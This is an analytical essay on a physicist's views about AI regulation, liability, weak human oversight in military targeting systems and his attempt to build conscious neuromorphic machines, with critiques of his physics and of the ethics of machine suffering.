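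EU law has since moved in the opposite direction from the one Otte feared. A new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. If it still controls the product after the sale, for instance through updates, it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system learned the dangerous behaviour later. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

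But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who loses a loan, a job or their freedom because of a wrong score gets nothing under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over other harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims can still claim damages if a company broke data protection law, but a score can be wrong without anyone breaking that law. EU liability law is therefore weakest for the decisions Otte wants to keep from AI.

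In practice, the blame often falls on the person nearest the machine rather than on the machine or its maker. Putting a person in charge can therefore protect the company as well as the public. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls people in this position *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

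### What the public may forbid

Otte doesn't expect the public to debate the mathematics of AI, but he thinks it must decide where companies and governments may use the technology. Like a blade, which can serve as a scalpel or a weapon, AI can be used for good or harm. In *Allgemeinbildung Künstliche Intelligenz* he says that guidelines are no longer enough and calls for binding laws. He told Wendland that other countries allowing a use is no excuse for allowing it at home, though he didn't want the EU to police the world.

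Wendland showed him a pyramid from the 2019 report of the Data Ethics Commission, an expert group appointed by the German government. It sorts algorithmic systems into five levels by how much harm they could do. Systems at the lowest level need no special rules, those above it need increasingly strict supervision, and those at the top should be completely or partially banned. Otte called this the right approach, but added that any system applied to individual people already belongs at the top level. That goes well beyond the Commission, which wanted credit scoring to continue under close supervision.

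The EU's AI Act of 2024 also sorts uses by risk, and it too is more permissive than Otte.

| Use | Otte in 2020 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Must not happen | Ban if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Face recognition | Must not happen | Ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
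| Credit scoring | Must not happen | Legal, with duties for high-risk systems |
| Court decisions | Only people may decide | Legal as an aid to judges, with the same duties; the preamble reserves the final decision for people |
| Choosing patients for treatment | Only people may decide | Legal in emergency triage, with the same duties |
| Combat robots | The public should decide | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

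The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems include human oversight. A person must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the Act says this person must watch for automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

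The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, comes closer to Otte's rule. Since 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The German credit agency Schufa argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as the decision if the bank relies on it heavily, so having a clerk sign off whatever the computer suggests does not satisfy the law.

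### AI, power and the person in the loop

In an opinion piece in Physik Journal (2025), Otte warns about a merger of AI and power. He expects AI to be used largely for surveillance, of technical processes as well as of people, and concludes that its risks outweigh its opportunities. A comparison with East Germany, which is not Otte's, makes the warning more concrete. Its secret police needed about 90,000 full-time employees, and even more informants, to watch 16 million people. Software can read messages and recognise faces without a staff of that size, so a government that has it needs the cooperation of far fewer people who might develop scruples or talk to the press.

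Otte also wrote that the war in Gaza showed that even a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the system's output, does not prevent misuse. He was referring to Lavender, an Israeli system that Yuval Abraham described in *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew about 10 per cent of these judgments were wrong. Some said they spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that early in the war the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant.

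The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could have checked all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. A check for the target's sex would have caught almost none of the errors. Otte is right that such a person in the loop protects nobody. But the officers' account also counts against his own 2020 rule, since in it people did decide about people. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and what independent information the person needs, and whether they can refuse without being punished for it. Even then it would guard only against the machine's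 errors, because checking Lavender's output would not have changed the number of civilian deaths that people had set as acceptable.

The same questions came up in 2026, in the American and Israeli war on Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude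 had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

These statements can all be true. Software can work as designed on an old record that lists a school as a military site, and a human can approve the strike without having time to check the record. An analyst with a paper map could have made the same mistake, but not while processing a thousand targets a day. If AI is only a tool, as Otte insists, responsibility stays with the people who chose the pace, maintained the data and approved the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the war began, so the public could not tell who these people were.

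## Should conscious machines be built?

Otte warns people not to see minds in machines. He thinks the software behind credit scores and target lists will never be conscious, however much it improves. But he believes different hardware could be, and he is trying to build a machine with at least a very basic form of consciousness.

In *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte calls this form machine consciousness. It would be neither human nor animal, because the machine is not alive. Otte told his audience in Jena that such machines would only ever reach the lowest level of consciousness, perception. He considers the risks manageable. But he objects to hybrid AI, in which machines are joined to living cells or organisms, and above all to links with human brain cells. He also wants society rather than science to set the limits this time.

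Otte's motive is practical. In the 2020 conversation that Wendland and colleagues published, he imagined a five-euro computer in every car that would really see instead of simulating sight. He hoped it would recognise traffic lights and pedestrians with at most a tenth of the artificial neurons that current systems need. When Wendland asked how dangerous such machines would be, Otte said that the danger depends on where they are used, not on whether they are conscious. He sees nothing wrong with a conscious computer in a car or in a robot that helps old people, but he thinks the public has to decide about combat robots.

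The benefit of a conscious car looks smaller now than it did in 2020. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a conscious computer, so a conscious car would have to be much better than they are to be worth a new kind of risk.

### How he thinks it would work

Otte starts from the observation that a person looking at a green slide sees green, but neither an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, nor an MRI scanner shows anything green. In Jena he considered three explanations. Conscious processes might be imaginary, but then the imagined picture must be stored somewhere. They might be identical with the activity of neurons, but that activity is electrical and not green. He therefore prefers the third explanation, that conscious processes have no energy in the usual sense and so do not interact with instruments.

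Physicists describe electrons and light with wave functions, from which they calculate energies. These energies are real numbers, which an instrument can display. Otte proposes that nature also contains wave functions whose energy is not a real number. *Vorschlag einer Systemtheorie des Geistes* ("Proposal for a Systems Theory of the Mind"; Otte, 2016) defines them using hypercomplex numbers, which can have several imaginary parts. Otte thinks that the processes they describe have no location in space, so they are neither inside nor outside the head. In his view, a brain that uses them is therefore already connected with the things it sees.

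He also believes that all matter contains traces of mind, but that only certain structures can combine them into consciousness. In his view, a digital chip cannot use these traces, even if its circuits copy nerve cells, because it turns everything into zeros and ones. He thinks an analog neuromorphic computer might be able to use them, and would build it from memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Quantum effects in the material would directly set the resistance, which would serve as the strength of a connection between two artificial neurons. He considers quantum computers suitable too.

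Otte is wrong to rule out the second explanation. A photo file of a meadow stores the colour green although nothing in the file is green, and the philosopher U. T. Place pointed out in 1956 that seeing green does not require anything green in the head. Instruments can also detect more than Otte allows. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Adrian Owen and colleagues (2006) asked a woman who seemed unconscious after a car accident to imagine playing tennis. Her scan resembled those of healthy volunteers, which suggested that she was aware. Otte is right that no scan shows what green looks like to her, and nobody has explained why brain activity comes with experience, but the lack of an explanation is not evidence for a new kind of energy.

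Otte compares consciousness to the electric field, which is invisible and which physicists discovered through the force it exerts on charged objects. The comparison works against him, because the field does carry energy. If conscious processes affect neurons, some neurons fire that otherwise would not, and instruments could in principle detect this. If conscious processes affect nothing, they can't help a car brake.

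The mathematics is also a problem, because Otte would need new physical laws for his waves as well as new numbers. In ordinary quantum physics, a wave with energy E changes over a time t by the factor e^(−iEt/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature. If E is real, the total probability of finding the particle somewhere stays at 1. If E has an imaginary part, so that E = a + ib, that probability is multiplied by e^(2bt/ħ) and either grows beyond 1 or shrinks towards 0. Physicists do use such energies, but to describe things that decay, such as unstable nuclei.

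It is possible to believe that hardware matters without accepting any of this. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, another guest in Wendland's podcast series, defends integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system influence one another. If the theory is right, a program on an ordinary computer has practically no consciousness even when it simulates a brain, while a neuromorphic computer could have some. Otte told Wendland that he considers the theory completely wrong, although it would support much of his position without requiring a new kind of energy.

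### What the experiments found

Otte came to the subject in about 2006, when he was working for the Bühler group in Switzerland and its owner wanted to know whether thoughts alone could influence material processes. A laboratory at Princeton had reported that people could slightly shift the output of random generators by willing it. Otte's group rebuilt the experiment with several hundred people, who watched a screen and tried to make the generator produce more ones or more zeros for a reward.

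He says the result was not statistically significant, but that some individuals did succeed. If 300 people take part and each has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, about 15 will pass without influencing anything. Only a second test of those who passed could show whether they had an ability, and he mentioned none. The Princeton laboratory, working with two German groups, failed to reproduce its own effect in 2000. Otte told Wendland that thoughts obviously influence matter, since he can raise his arm whenever he likes. Nobody disputes that he can, but people disagree about whether the intention to raise it is itself a process in the brain.

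Otte's forecasts for conscious machines have slipped. In September 2020 he expected neuromorphic computers with the first traces of consciousness within two or three years. In *Das große Staffelfinale* (Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, 2021), a round table where school students questioned him and six other guests, he allowed ten years. In Jena, after the original two or three years had passed, he said only that it might be possible. He has always been more cautious about a machine equal to a human being. In 2020 he said it was two or three hundred years away, if it ever comes, and that he was glad of that.

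In Jena he also announced a test that could support his theory. One quantum computer, for example in Germany, would run certain calculations while another, 6,000 kilometres away in the United States, ran its own. The two would have no physical contact and no entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Under ordinary physics, the first machine's calculations should therefore make no difference to the second. It would be a remarkable finding if the results were correlated more strongly than chance, shared software or other ordinary causes could explain.

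He said the test does not conflict with the no-communication theorem, which rules out sending messages through entanglement, because the machines are not entangled. But the theorem also covers separate systems that are not entangled. If the effect existed, someone in Germany could signal to America by choosing whether to run the calculation. As of December 2026, no result was known. Otte's research programme runs until 2028, so the test may not have been run yet.

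Otte also expects to convince people by performance, and he told Wendland that philosophers will listen once he has built a machine that recognises objects a thousand times better than today's. In Jena he said that a person can learn to tell dogs from cats from three to five examples, while a deep learning system needs thousands, and he attributed part of the difference to consciousness. But a child who sees a cat for the first time has already spent a long time looking at the world, and a network trained on millions of other pictures can also learn a new category from a few examples. Otte does not accept conversation or driving by software as evidence of a mind because he thinks they could be simulation, and he would have to apply the same objection to his own machine.

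No independent review of Otte's book *Maschinenbewusstsein* has turned up. Its publisher, Campus Verlag, advertised it in September 2021 with the prediction that certain machines would soon have rudimentary consciousness. Otte himself tells readers that experts still dispute many of the results he presents.

### Could such a machine suffer?

Even if Otte's theory is wrong, his hardware might be conscious for other reasons, such as those Koch gives. Otte's test by field of use would then be too narrow, because it covers only the machine's effects on people. If the machine can suffer, how people treat it also matters, and a care robot needs as much thought as a combat robot.

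In the heading of one part of his book, Otte denies that machine consciousness can develop feelings or a will. A machine that sees red but cannot like or mind anything would not suffer. So his claim that the risks are manageable depends heavily on whether perception can exist without feeling.

Two guests at the round table rejected this middle position from opposite sides. Joachim Weinhardt, a theologian, argued that a machine that is aware of what it is like to be itself can suffer. Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher, replied that no AI shows any sign of consciousness. He said a fridge never feels too warm, however many feedback systems engineers add, because it lacks the elementary sense of self that he knows only from living things.

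Medical evidence partly supports Otte. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can say where something hurts and how much, but they don't mind the pain, and some smile while a doctor pricks them. Sensation can therefore occur without suffering. But these patients have other feelings, so their condition doesn't show that a being without any feelings could perceive consciously. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues in *The Hidden Spring* (2021) that conscious perception depends on feeling. Damage to a small region of the brainstem can abolish consciousness, while children born with almost no cortex, the brain's outer layer, still laugh and cry. If Solms is right, a machine that perceives consciously also feels.

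Otte's account of pain makes his position harder to defend. At the round table he described pain as a useful product of evolution, since nobody who has burned a hand on a hotplate touches one again. He doubted that plants feel pain, because they could not run away from it. But a robot can move out of danger, so engineers who want it to avoid damage have a reason to give it something like pain. Otte may think that only living things can feel, but then he would have to explain why dead matter can support perception but not pain.

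Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who also took part in the round table, draws the opposite practical conclusion. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, experiences some of its states as bad, and cannot recognise that these states are only representations. As Otte describes it, his machine would be conscious but would have no bad states, so by Metzinger's criteria it would not suffer. The ban would still cover it, because Otte aims to create consciousness and nobody knows how to check that the other conditions are absent.

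Metzinger also worries about how many machines could suffer, since people can copy a machine as often as they like. Germany has about 49 million cars. If each contained Otte's five-euro computer, and there was a 1 per cent chance that these computers suffer, the expected number of suffering machines would be 490,000. Nobody has the good theory of feeling that Otte would need to defend a lower figure than 1 per cent.

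A ban could also hold up research that helps doctors to recognise consciousness in patients who cannot speak. Its scope would be hard to define, because experts disagree about whether ordinary software could be conscious. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues use theories of human consciousness to derive features to look for in a machine, such as a central store that makes information available to all its parts. They assume for this purpose that the right computation could be enough for consciousness. If it is, a program could be conscious, and Otte is wrong about which hardware poses the danger.

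The neuroscientist Anil Seth is closer to Otte. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and suspects that it depends on being alive. He thinks current AI is unlikely to be conscious, but that consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, which is the direction Otte wants to take. Although Seth shares Otte's doubts about software, he argues in *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026) that creating conscious AI would be a bad idea.

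Metzinger's proposed ban may be too broad, but Otte is too confident in calling the risks "manageable". Cars can already drive without consciousness, so people who want to add it should first give good reasons to think it would not cause suffering.

### The line at living cells

The harm Otte fears most would come from a further step, joining machines with human cells. He calls this transhumanism, though the word usually means the wider aim of improving people through technology. His reason seems to be that living cells could supply the feelings and will he says machines lack, since he goes on to discuss what he calls "AI chimeras" in the same chapter where he denies that machines have either.

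This line is easier to defend than his permission for neuromorphic hardware, because nerve cells are the only material we know can support consciousness. Computers already use them. Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022) at the Australian company Cortical Labs connected about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to a computer and reported that the cells learned to play a simple version of the game Pong. In 2025 the company began selling a computer that contains living human neurons. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the Pong experiment used, so suffering in such small cultures is unlikely, but nobody knows at what size that would change.

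Taken literally, Otte's line would also forbid treatments he presumably does not want to forbid. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which let them hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, and electrodes deep in the brain ease the tremor of Parkinson's disease. These devices help a person who can agree to them and have them switched off, whereas the neurons in a dish are used to run the machine and cannot object.

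Otte writes that nobody forces a society to take such a path. But if the public decides only where conscious machines may work, the machines will already exist. The public would have to decide before then whether to create them at all, and Otte's research is already under way. He told Wendland that if his group did not succeed, colleagues in the United States or China would. That may be true, but in the same conversation he refused to accept other countries' actions as an excuse.

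### Earthworms and machines

In the introduction to *Maschinenbewusstsein*, Otte previews the book's closing thought by asking whether people who have built a conscious machine out of dead minerals can still deny consciousness to an earthworm, which is at least alive. He expects that we will come to see nature differently, and welcomes a British plan to recognise the feelings of vertebrates in law. Parliament passed that law in 2022 without the prompt of a conscious machine, and included octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a review of the scientific evidence.

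The thought is humane, but it is hard to reconcile with Otte's view that we may build such machines. If perception alone is enough to make us reconsider how we treat an earthworm, it should also make us reconsider how we treat the machine, and a conscious car is then more than a car that drives better. If only beings with feelings count, Otte's machine gives us no reason to treat animals differently, because he says it would have no feelings.
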